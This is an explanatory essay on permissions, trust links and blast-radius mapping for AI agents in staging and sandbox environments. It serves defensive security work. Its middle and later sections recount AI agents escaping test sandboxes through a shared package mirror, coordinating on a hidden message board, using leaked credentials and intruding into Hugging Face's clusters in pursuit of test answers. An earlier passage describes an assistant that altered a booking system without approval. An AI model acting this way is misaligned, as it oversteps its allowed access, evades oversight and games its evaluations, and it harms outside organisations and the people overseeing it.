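# Trust boundaries and permissions for AI agents in test, staging and sandbox environments

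## Test environments, trust boundaries and why protection is weaker there

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a command line, a browser or the programming interfaces of other software. Companies often run agents first in a test system, a staging copy or a sandbox, where a mistake should do little damage. These environments usually have weaker protection than the live systems that serve customers, but other systems may still accept passwords, network traffic and code from them. Whoever sets limits on an agent there has to know what it can access inside the environment and which outside systems will accept what it sends.

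### A coding agent in a staging system

Suppose a company sells theatre tickets online. Its checkout page charges some customers the booking fee twice, and an engineer asks a coding agent to find and fix the fault. The live website, with its real customers and card payments, is the company's production system. The engineer keeps the agent out of production and has it work in staging, a near-copy where the company tries changes before releasing them. Staging runs the same web server and database software as production, holds records for a few thousand invented customers, and connects to a practice version of the payment provider's service.

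The model only produces text. Software called the harness passes the engineer's instruction to the model, runs the commands the model requests and returns the results. For example, the model requests the checkout code and the harness fetches it. The model then requests a test run, and the harness runs the tests and sends back the failures. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes agents as models that call tools in a loop on a user's behalf.

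The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, uses "harness" more broadly. In its November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, the testing harness also includes the controls and monitoring that constrain the agent. The difference matters when reading a supplier's product description, because a harness in the narrow sense runs whatever the model requests unless somebody has added a check.

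Staging is one of several non-production environments. Programmers write code in a development environment, often on their own laptops, and run automated checks on it in a test environment. AI companies also have training environments, where a model practises tasks while its developers adjust it, and evaluation environments, where testers measure what it can do. These names describe an environment's purpose, while "sandbox" describes its isolation. A sandbox should keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. An evaluation environment may or may not be a sandbox. The ticket company's staging system is not one, since it has to reach the payment provider, the company's code repository and the public servers from which programmers download software packages.

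To work there, the agent needs credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that a system accepts as proof of who is making a request or what they may do. It has a password for the staging database and a token for the code repository. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) distinguishes authentication, which verifies who is making a request, from authorisation, which grants that party access to something. Credentials tend to blur these two steps. The repository may correctly authenticate the agent's token and then apply an authorisation that somebody set years ago for another purpose. The paper calls the entity that holds authorisations the principal and treats it as the unit of accountability. If the engineer lends the agent a personal token, the repository's logs will attribute everything the agent did to the engineer.

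When the agent sends its repaired code to the repository, the code crosses a trust boundary. A trust boundary is a point where requests, data or code pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, so somebody should check what crosses it. The company's network diagram may show staging and production as separate, but both use the same repository, so code from staging can reach production.

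Permissions and tasks each have a scope: the resources, actions, environment and period they cover. The engineer's task is to read, edit and test the checkout code and the staging database in the staging environment this afternoon. The repository token might allow a year of access to every repository the company owns. The agent has this much access because the token was available and worked, not because anyone chose to grant it.

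### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege addresses that gap. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to do the job. Their main reason was that a program with few privileges can do only limited harm through an accident or an error. They also argued that the principle makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold that privilege and need to be examined.

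In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted designers to list what a program may do and refuse everything else by default. If an administrator leaves an item off this list for the ticket agent, the agent fails at some step and the engineer soon hears about it. If the administrator instead lists what the agent may not do and forgets an item, the agent keeps access that no one intended, and ordinary work doesn't reveal it.

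Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare at installation which permissions it needs, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether each has a use. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to read, only a task in plain language that can change halfway through. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to post a comment saying the work is finished on a numbered issue in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no access to the rest of GitLab or the user's browser session.

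Next the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write anything, so its permissions should shrink. But its working memory may now contain text that strangers wrote on the page, and that text could influence software that derives new permissions from the memory. Clearing the memory is secure but discards what the agent has learned. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an unsolved research problem, and it is one reason a company will often have to settle for permissions somewhat wider than the task requires.

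Even a program whose permissions are justified can use them on behalf of someone who should not have them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare let its compiler write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, even though the user did not, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

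Hardy found no faulty line of code. The routine that wrote the debugging output was correct when written but became wrong when Tymshare added the licence. The problem was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. Checking file names would not have fixed this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. Tymshare tried a system call that let the compiler choose between these authorities, but soon had programs that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. To name an output file, the user must give the compiler a capability for it, which he can do only if he has one.

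The ticket company could lose data in the same way. Suppose its deployment service has credentials for both staging and production, and copies finished software to whichever one is named in a configuration file. The agent is allowed to edit configuration files. If it enters the wrong name, the service overwrites part of the live website, even though the agent never held a production password. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and Hardy does not report whether his user intended any.

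The agent can also be the deputy. It has the engineer's authority while it reads bug reports from the public, so someone may be able to redirect it by planting instructions in a report. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

### How intruders used a Microsoft test system

Non-production systems were causing serious breaches before companies put agents in them. In January 2024 Microsoft (2024) disclosed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been reading its corporate email. The US and UK governments attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attack began in late November 2023, and Microsoft's security team detected it on 12 January. The intruders guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant. A tenant is one organisation's separate instance of a cloud service, with its own users and settings. The intruders then copied emails and attachments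 from the accounts of senior leaders and of employees in the legal, cybersecurity and other departments. Microsoft did not attribute the attack to a vulnerability in its products.

Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains how intruders got from a stolen test account into the company's corporate environment. The account should have given them access to a test tenant and little else. It lacked multifactor authentication, the second proof of identity that many companies require at sign-in. From the account, the intruders took control of an old test application that used OAuth, an open standard that gives applications access to data according to permissions a user has set. The application had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment, and the intruders used it to give their own applications a role that allows access to mailboxes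 in the company's email service.

The test system therefore mattered because the test application had elevated access to the corporate environment. Multifactor authentication might have stopped these intruders at the first step, but the application would still have had that access, and anyone who later got hold of it by other means could have used it. Without that access, the weak password would have put only the test tenant at risk.

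Microsoft did not explain why a test application had such access. *OAuth attack against Microsoft by Midnight Blizzard*, an analysis by the security vendor Astrix, offers a possible explanation. A programmer builds an application in the test tenant and wants to see it work with production, so someone signs in to the production tenant as an administrator and consents to it there. The application works and the company releases it, but the programmer forgets to delete the test tenant's copy, which can still open every mailbox in both tenants. Astrix was guessing, but the sequence is believable because a busy team might take each step in good faith.

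In January Microsoft had no evidence that the intruders had reached its source code. By March, according to a company statement reposted in *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (Dissent, 2024), it had evidence that the group had used information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. The group was also trying to use various kinds of secrets it had found. Microsoft still had no evidence that the customer-facing systems it hosts had been compromised.

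### Why non-production systems get less protection

Organisations commonly base a system's protection on the information it holds. For instance, in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has agencies scale their monitoring to a system's security category. A staging system full of invented customer records will rate low on most such scales. That is reasonable as far as theft is concerned, since a thief gains nothing by copying those records. But the rating does not account for the harm that a person or agent using the system could do to others.

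In 2026, models being tested by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, got into the systems of three outside organisations. The company's report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), acknowledges that a test range can seem low-risk because all its targets are fictional. Anthropic now argues that evaluation environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system in which its models run.

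Much of the credential problem comes from convenience. A near-copy of production is useful only if it behaves like production, so it must log in to many of the same services. Copying the existing token takes a minute, whereas somebody has to create a second set of accounts, renew them and keep track of which is which. The service that accepts the token cannot distinguish the test system from production, so it gives both the same access. The programmer in Astrix's hypothetical example took a similar shortcut by getting consent from a production administrator, because that was the quickest way to find out whether the application worked.

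Old accounts survive with weak protection because security policies tend to apply only when accounts or tenants are created. Microsoft said of its own case that if a team had set up the same tenant in 2024, mandatory policy would have switched on multifactor authentication, but the existing tenant stayed as it was. Nobody complains about an abandoned test account either, because no customer depends on it and the people who made it may have changed jobs. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use because nobody tries them. Microsoft advised other companies to audit the privileges of every identity and to look hardest at those that are unrecognised, no longer used or more privileged than their purpose requires.

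Monitoring is lighter in test environments partly because strange behaviour is normal there. Programs crash, logins fail and traffic goes to unexpected places, so alerts tuned for production would go off constantly. Sometimes testers deliberately leave monitoring out. When the UK's AI Security Institute measured how well Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, could attack simulated networks, the environments had no active defenders, no alerting and no software watching individual machines for intruders, as ASD (2026) noted in April. That is a defensible way to measure an attacker's raw ability, but any warning that the model was straying outside the simulated network would have had to come from elsewhere.

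At Anthropic, a gap of this kind went unnoticed for months. Neither the company nor Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it was using, knew that the test machines could reach the internet. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic found all three on 24 July, one day after it began searching its records, which suggests that the evidence was easy to find once someone looked. Anthropic believes that real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

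Testers deliberately weaken protection further when they evaluate AI models. Developers surround a public model with safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block misuse. These safeguards spoil a test of what the model can do, because testers can't tell whether a blocked attempt would have succeeded. Anthropic's evaluations therefore ran without the usual classifiers and misuse monitoring. The models kept their safety training, which the company removes only in special "helpful-only" versions. Anthropic judges that its public safeguards would have blocked what the models did, and that leaving them off is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. ASD wrote its November guidance with tests like these in mind, in which testers reduce or disable a model's safeguards to see the full extent of its abilities. Protection then depends mostly on the test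 environment, and test environments tend to be neglected.

### What existing standards require

Standards bodies have told organisations for years to keep these environments apart. NIST issued the current revision of its catalogue of controls in 2020 and amended it in August 2025. One control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments*, has organisations analyse changes in a separate test environment before putting them into operation. The separation must keep test activity from affecting operations and operational information from entering the test environment. The page tags this control HIGH, NIST's label for systems whose failure would do the most harm, so operators of lesser systems may not have to comply. Under another control, reproduced in *SA-3 System Development Life Cycle*, organisations must protect preproduction environments "commensurate with risk" and must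 approve, document and control any use of live data there. NIST also has organisations identify where information passes through a connected system to other systems, and cut off those exchanges when they cannot verify the controls on the systems beyond. Control 8.31 of the international standard ISO/IEC 27001:2022, as worded on Cloudaware's *8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments*, requires organisations to separate and secure their development, testing and production environments. How much separation is enough depends on which production problems the organisation needs to avoid, according to ISMS.online's *ISO 27001 Annex A 8.31*, a vendor's summary of the accompanying guidance. A company that followed all this carefully would probably have found and removed a grant like the one in Microsoft's test tenant. But "commensurate with risk" leaves the assessor to judge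 the size of the risk, and an assessor who considers only the data staging holds will still give it a low rating.

### What changes when the occupant is an agent

When a connection is refused, an ordinary program reports an error and stops, or tries the same connection again. An agent receives the error as text and chooses its next action, which may be a different way to reach the same goal. People use agents for this ability, since a coding agent that gave up at the first missing package would be of little use. But the agent may not distinguish an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose from an accidental one.

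In August, ASD (2026) described an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. Without approval, it altered the booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model that could not reach its assigned target scanned roughly 9,000 others on the internet. Agents with unfinished tasks try unwanted paths in normal use, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's observation that nobody does. An agent may find and use an overlooked permission within an afternoon, even if that permission had caused no harm in staging for five years.

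Agents also run in great numbers, so even a small chance of failure matters. If a check fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a hypothetical check, such as another AI model's judgement, that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests. Over 100 attempts, the probability that it lets at least one through is 63%. An attacker can also search for a request that gets through and then repeat it. Engineers traditionally build security on more predictable components, such as hardware and operating-system kernels. For example, a hardware rule against running certain data as code holds every time.

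Rare failures are hard to see in advance for the same reason. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and traced its three incidents to six of them, about one run in 23,500. If every run had carried that risk equally, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of showing no failures. The risk was uneven, since four of the six runs came from a single evaluation. A trial that included that evaluation would have been more likely to reveal a failure, and most other trials would have been less likely to. The ticket company can learn very little about what its agent will do over a year from a few dozen pilot runs without a failure.

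The largest change concerns environments that hold nothing worth stealing. Anthropic ran its evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or to customer data. This setup was sound by the usual rating and did protect Anthropic, but outsiders were harmed. The same happened when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic concluded that an advanced agent can be a substantial threat by itself, even when it can't reach sensitive information.

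The argument that agents only expose old mistakes fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. Anthropic leans towards this view itself and considers its incidents closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than to a failure of the model's alignment. Its models went out through a connection that somebody had left open and got into outside systems by basic means such as weak passwords. A check of the network before the first run could have prevented all of it. In the OpenAI case, the models got out through a previously unknown vulnerability, which a check for open connections would not have found. Ordinary discipline would have prevented some of these incidents, and a company that lacks it should start there, but it cannot assume that this will be enough for a model that can find new flaws.

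ASD advises testers to start by working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access, and not to rely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards alone. Its guidance is for tests of cyber capabilities and for agents in cyber defence, but the method suits the ticket company equally well. The invented customer records in the staging database still need little protection, but the repository token, deployment service and internet connection need about as much as in production, because an agent can do the same things with them from staging.

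## How trust passes from one component to the next

An agent in staging can change production without a production password if some system in between accepts what the agent sends and acts on it. This indirect access, gained without direct permission, is called transitive access. It depends on trust links, the points where one component acts on a request, a file or a name because of where it seems to come from. The receiving component checks different things at different links, so removing each link takes different measures.

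### The kinds of trust link

The simplest way for trust to pass between components is through a shared credential. When several programs use the same password or token, each gets every permission that any of them needs. If the ticket company's agent uses the same repository token as the deployment service, the agent can do whatever the deployment service can. Giving each program its own credential prevents this.

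Other links come from services that make requests on behalf of their clients. One example is a package mirror, an internal server that fetches and stores software packages so that other machines need not contact the public internet. If the ticket company's mirror fetches from any address it is given, an agent in a sandbox with no internet connection of its own can contact any address through it. The mirror is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it uses its own network permission for a client that has none. A separate firewall can limit where the mirror may connect, whatever its clients request.

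Trust passes between programs that never contact each other when one reads what another has written to a shared store, such as a folder, database, job queue or cache. Suppose the staging agent saves a price list in a shared folder, and the production website loads the folder's contents every night. Both programs are acting within their permissions, but nobody has decided whether production should trust files from staging. Stopping the agent isn't enough, because the file stays in the folder. The company can give each environment its own store or have production check the file before loading it.

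A standing grant lets an account in one tenant, cloud project or company act in another until somebody withdraws it. The old test application with access to Microsoft's corporate email had such a grant. Grants tend to outlast their purpose. Microsoft has since reported that 51% of the workload identities (accounts that belong to software, not people) observed in production were completely inactive. An inactive account keeps its grants, so setting an expiry date on them is a better safeguard than planning to review them.

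Agents can also pass a role to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the task. It is easiest to run the sub-agent with its parent's credentials, but then a sub-agent that the ticket agent starts only to read bug reports can also change code in the repository. The harness could give the sub-agent a narrower credential, but somebody has to work out what access each part of the task needs.

Messages between agents pass trust even when no credential changes hands. The model receives a message as text, alongside the user's instructions, and the text does not prove who wrote it. If the sub-agent reports that the engineer has approved a release, the parent may go ahead, even though the claim came from a stranger's bug report. To prevent this, the deployment service should check for approval in a record that no agent can write to.

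Systems also treat names as proof of identity. A program that sends data to a domain, or requests a package by name, reaches whoever controls that name at the time. For example, if the ticket company's staging system emails test receipts to an invented domain, a stranger could register the domain and receive them. With packages, the program can store a cryptographic fingerprint of the version it expects and reject anything that doesn't match.

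Moving from one component to the next sometimes requires a software flaw and sometimes only permissions that somebody has already granted. A supplier can patch a flaw, but an unwanted permission keeps working in a fully patched system, and its use looks normal in the logs.

### OpenAI's sandboxes and their package mirror

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing crossed nearly every kind of link described above. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on these events. The July tests used ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security vulnerabilities.

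Each run had its own container, an isolated environment with tools such as a command line, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI meant some runs to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through a central service called WebCache. The containers got packages from internal mirrors, including Artifactory, JFrog software that OpenAI hosted itself.

The containers had no direct connection to the internet, and OpenAI meant them to be isolated from one another. But they could use the same mirror, and many of them logged in to it with the same credential. The mirror also gave them a shared store, made requests on their behalf and could connect to the internet.

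### A message board that needed no flaw

On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the files, but the attempt left a file on the mirror. Four days later another agent, which was missing a protein database, reasoned that an agent in some other environment might have it and left a note on the mirror asking for it. By 13 May other agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

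OpenAI says the agents built this message board with the shared credential and without exploiting a vulnerability. The company had issued the credential for installing packages and describes it in its timeline as a reader credential. The agents were linked through the mirror, which OpenAI had trusted as a source of software, although each agent could see anything the others left there.

Agents could still communicate after OpenAI removed their shared credential. OpenAI removed it from new research runs on 5 and 6 July, after agents had caused an outage, and rebuilt the mirror. On 8 July agents started a new message board by putting their messages into folder names. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by staff of the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that this second board needed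 only the minimal permissions for installing packages. As the investigators understand it, Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. Agents could see which packages other agents had fetched, which was how some of them first noticed the others.

A cache of this kind keeps a record of requests, so a client with read-only access can still leave traces that other clients can find. OpenAI could have given each run a separate cache, or filled a mirror in advance and stopped it from storing anything at a client's request. However, separate caches download the same packages repeatedly, and a mirror filled in advance will lack any package its operators did not expect to be needed.

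### Egress through the mirror

Egress, or network traffic leaving an environment, required a software flaw in the case of the sealed containers. By 26 May, agents had found one that let them contact outside addresses through Artifactory, a service that makes requests on others' behalf. They relied partly on what they had read on the message board.

Agents whose runs included WebCache got further on the same day without needing that flaw. They found six Hugging Face user tokens that people had exposed on the public internet. Through WebCache, they used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and host a small relay program there, which forwarded requests to other sites. OpenAI mentions no vulnerability in WebCache. The service was provided for looking things up, but it carried strangers' credentials and requests that changed another company's site. Refusing to carry both would have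 stopped the agents from doing this. OpenAI has no evidence that the episode is connected to the July intrusion.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found a new flaw in an old Artifactory function for renewing tokens. They used it to turn the shared credential into an administrator's, and for the next eight days they could run commands on the mirror. The attack depended on both the flaw and the permission, because the agents needed a valid credential to exploit the flaw. The activity overloaded the mirror on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

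Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt mirror within about a day. On 9 July, one of them gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then exploited another part of Artifactory to reach the internet. The firewall worked as configured, but it allowed requests from the trusted mirror, and the agent could make the mirror send them.

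A list of permitted destinations for the mirror, enforced on separate equipment, would have blocked most of this traffic, but not all of it, because public package services let strangers publish. The agents had a login for somebody else's account on a software storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 13 July they uploaded a package there and had Artifactory fetch it, and a flaw in how Artifactory processed the package gave them control of the mirror again. If Organization 1 had been on the list, the firewall would have let the package through. Disconnecting the mirror from the internet would have removed this route entirely, but staff would then have had to bring in every new package.

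### About 1,200 agents on one board

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the July board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the board and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The participants were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. The agents that went looking for a way to cheat usually had a task that could not be solved.

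The previous section's formula for rare failures assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 86%, but if the agents are isolated from each other, the expected number that get out is only two. If they share a board, every agent that reads about the first success may be able to use the same method. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them. The next day the same agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and another agent reproduced the method and posted its version on the board. Hundreds of agents then dropped other work to join in.

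The board also shows how readily agents accept messages from each other. Nobody had given any agent authority over the rest, but one sent out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. In 30 randomly chosen transcripts, nine agents had at some point taken on work that traced back to this coordinator. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined the attack. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

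These counts are estimates. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. There was so much text that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so their findings are better evidence of how the agents behaved than for any verdict on the company.

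### Credentials that strangers had left in public

Outside OpenAI's network, the agents relied largely on credentials that other people had published by mistake. They took the login for the Organization 1 account from a public archive of pasted text, and on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face tokens with read and write access in a public Hugging Face dataset. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the incident involved four accounts on four services. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

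None of these logins required a flaw, because the services were built to trust whoever presented the token. OpenAI could not revoke other people's credentials, so it could have prevented the logins only by keeping the agents off the internet. The account owners could have used tokens that expired or were read-only. Hugging Face could have searched its public datasets for its own tokens and revoked any it found.

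The agents also needed a machine to work from. They found one at Modal, a company that rents out computing power, where a customer was running an application for CyberGym, another set of security tasks. The application was open to the internet and required no login. An agent exploited it to take full control of the customer's container. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Modal's own platform was not at fault and that Hugging Face corrected its account to say so. A login requirement would have closed this route, or at least made the agents find a credential first.

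### From one worker to several clusters at Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets users upload datasets, and programs called workers open them on its production systems, so the workers act on behalf of strangers. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that used a flaw in Hugging Face's software to make a worker send back some of its own files, including credentials for the production environment. Later that day a second flaw let agents run commands on a worker. The damage from these flaws depended on what the workers held. If Hugging Face had opened uploads in a sandbox without production credentials, the first flaw would have revealed much less.

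Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were involved, describes an intruder that moved from one worker to the machine it ran on, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and entered several internal clusters over a weekend. A cluster is a group of machines managed together to run software. OpenAI reports that its agents went from their first commands on a single worker to administrative access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours, and that they ran code on 41 workers.

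Hugging Face later gave the full sequence in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agent moved through the company using identities rather than further exploits. The cloud provider's internal service that gives each machine its credentials also answered requests from the compromised worker. The agent could then act as the machine and request tokens for other accounts. Hugging Face blocked the workers' access to that service after the incident.

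The agent gained the most access through a standing grant. Someone setting up a connector, an internal service shared by several clusters, had mistakenly put its account in the group with unrestricted administrative rights. The agent read the connector's credential from the cluster's stored secrets. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* reports that a single production record there held 136 keys. Hugging Face found that the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second. A separate account for each cluster, with only the rights the connector used, would have limited the agent to what the connector was meant to do.

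The same stored secrets contained a key for the company's private network. The agents used it to enrol the rented container at Modal as if it were one of Hugging Face's own machines, since the network required only the key as proof that a machine belonged there. This brought 181 enrolled devices within reach, and from there the agents got to the source code. OpenAI reports that they downloaded four private repositories, changed one and opened a draft proposal that set off automated checks, but that nothing was merged or released. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes in its repositories. This is compatible with OpenAI's account if the review looked at what remained after the draft branch was deleted.

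An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two OpenAI models involved, gained much less access from a similar start. It obtained temporary credentials for another worker's machine, which let it read information about that machine and worker. The cluster denied its requests for wider listings and for the cluster's secrets. Narrow permissions limited access in that case, until other agents found a permission that let them bypass those limits.

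Delinea's *Every credential was a read* divides the intrusion into twelve steps. In ten the agent read something, and in the other two it created tokens from material it had already read. Delinea sells software for managing access, so this reading suits its business, but noze reads the intrusion the same way. This reading also helps explain how an unsystematic attack got so far. Forlini reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and says most of them failed. Trying a credential takes an agent almost no effort, and a few of the ones this agent found gave far more access than anyone intended.

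The harm to customers was smaller than this access would have allowed. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to be connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many of them already believed their tasks had no solution. Either way, the agents' narrow interest limited the damage much more than Hugging Face's permissions did.

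### Links back into OpenAI

The agents also targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure, though the company says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. Starting on 9 July, an agent used a flaw in Artifactory to store its own container image, the packaged software from which a container starts, under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. Any system that requested the trusted image by name could then have received and run the agent's version, but OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. Checking the image's fingerprint, rather than only its name, would have exposed the substitution.

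On 19 July, agents in a separate run, based on a different model, found a signing key and some code that the earlier agents had left in the mirror's cache. Anyone could read that part of the cache without logging in. The new agents used the key to make themselves administrators and later reached credentials for OpenAI's cloud services. This did not require the earlier runs to be active. To prevent it after the first intrusion, OpenAI would have had to clear the cache and replace the key, as well as stop the agents.

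### OpenAI's explanation and the earlier warnings

OpenAI attributes the incident to unexpected coordination between agents, previously unknown vulnerabilities and indirect network paths. It says its controls balanced security and utility based on how it understood the threat at the time. Some runs needed packages or web pages, which the environment provided.

This view has good support. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff in JFrog's release notes, so the flaws were real and new to the supplier. Running an internal mirror is also ordinary practice and safer than letting every container contact public registries. In early May, few security teams would have listed a package cache as a way agents might communicate.

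But the flaws mattered as much as they did because OpenAI let agents with no internet access share a server that had it. Anonymous access to the server may have made this worse. According to JFrog's release notes, as reported by The Hacker News, the flaws could combine into a critical attack if the operator had enabled that setting, which is off by default and which JFrog advises against in production. OpenAI's timeline records agents obtaining tokens anonymously on 9 July, which would fit with the setting being on, although OpenAI does not say whether it was.

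The claim about how OpenAI understood the threat is harder to accept for July than for May. Around 26 May an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June responders to a security alert traced suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that somebody had taken over the mirror as administrator. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not see at that time that the board existed or why the communication between agents mattered, but other people in the company had already seen both the board and the escape route. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

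On 5 and 6 July, responders closed the known holes, revoked credentials and rebuilt the server. That would have been a reasonable response to an outside intruder, but these intruders were agents OpenAI was testing, and the company started more of them on 7 July. Some ran on a model that had been in training while the first board and the route to the internet were open. Closing the known holes gave little protection because the agents had shown they could find others.

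On 20 July OpenAI blocked the research containers' access to Artifactory, and it later removed the mirror from that environment. It also cut back WebCache and, at first, blocked all outbound traffic from the containers. OpenAI could have taken the same steps on 6 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, though research that needed packages or web pages would have stopped for a while.

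## Mapping everything an agent can reach

OpenAI had blocked direct internet connections from its sandboxes, but its agents got out through a mirror that could connect to both the sandboxes and the internet. A company can look for such routes before it starts an agent by mapping which systems can influence which others. Working out from the map what the agent can reach is simple enough to do on paper, but finding out what belongs on the map is much harder.

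### Drawing the map

The assessor first lists the systems the agent can connect to, the systems those connect to in turn, and every credential that works on any of them. For each credential, the list should record every place that stores it and every system that accepts it. Network diagrams help only a little because they show the connections somebody planned. *Sola-Visibility-ISPM*, a 2026 benchmark for AI systems that answer questions about a company's accounts, contains questions an assessor can reuse, such as which secrets each resource holds, which access keys are more than 90 days old and which roles trust accounts outside the organisation.

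The list will be long. *AI Identity* (2026) cites an analysis of 27 million accounts and credentials belonging to software, which outnumbered people's by 144 to 1. It also reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys. An agent on a shared key may have no entry of its own, so the assessor has to look up everything the key opens.

Next, the assessor draws an arrow from X to Y wherever someone who controlled X could change Y's data, run code on Y or read what Y should keep private. An arrow may point against the flow of data. For example, a build server, which turns source code into finished software, may read both a code repository and a password store. One arrow goes from the repository to the build server, because the server runs whatever code the repository contains. Another goes from the build server to the password store, because anyone who controls the server can read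 the passwords.

The assessor then follows the arrows from the agent, marks each system they lead to, continues from those systems, and stops when a round adds nothing new. Formally, let *V* be the set of systems, including the agent *a*, and let *E* be the set of arrows, each written as a pair (*x*, *y*). The transitive closure *E*⁺ contains (*x*, *y*) whenever one or more arrows lead in sequence from *x* to *y*. The reachable set is

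Reach(*a*) = {*y* : (*a*, *y*) ∈ *E*⁺}.

The search takes at most as many rounds as there are systems, since every round except the last adds at least one system to the reachable set. Security researchers also call this set the blast radius. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agent systems, describes it as all the resources a subject can access in a graph of permissions.

A cut is a set of arrows whose removal leaves the agent with no path to a protected system. If *C* is a cut for the system *p* and the assessor repeats the search without the arrows in *C*, then *p* is no longer in Reach(*a*). Removing an arrow means changing the actual environment, for example by revoking a permission, blocking a connection or stopping one program from loading another's files.

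### A worked example

This invented example is a simplified version of the ticket company's systems. It has nine arrows.

| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Staging database, package mirror, code repository | The agent can write to all three |
| Code repository | Build server | The build server runs code from the repository |
| Package mirror | Build server | The build server installs packages from the mirror |
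| Package mirror | Internet | The mirror fetches packages from public servers |
| Build server | Secrets store | The build server can read the stored passwords |
| Secrets store | Production database, backups | The store holds the passwords for both |

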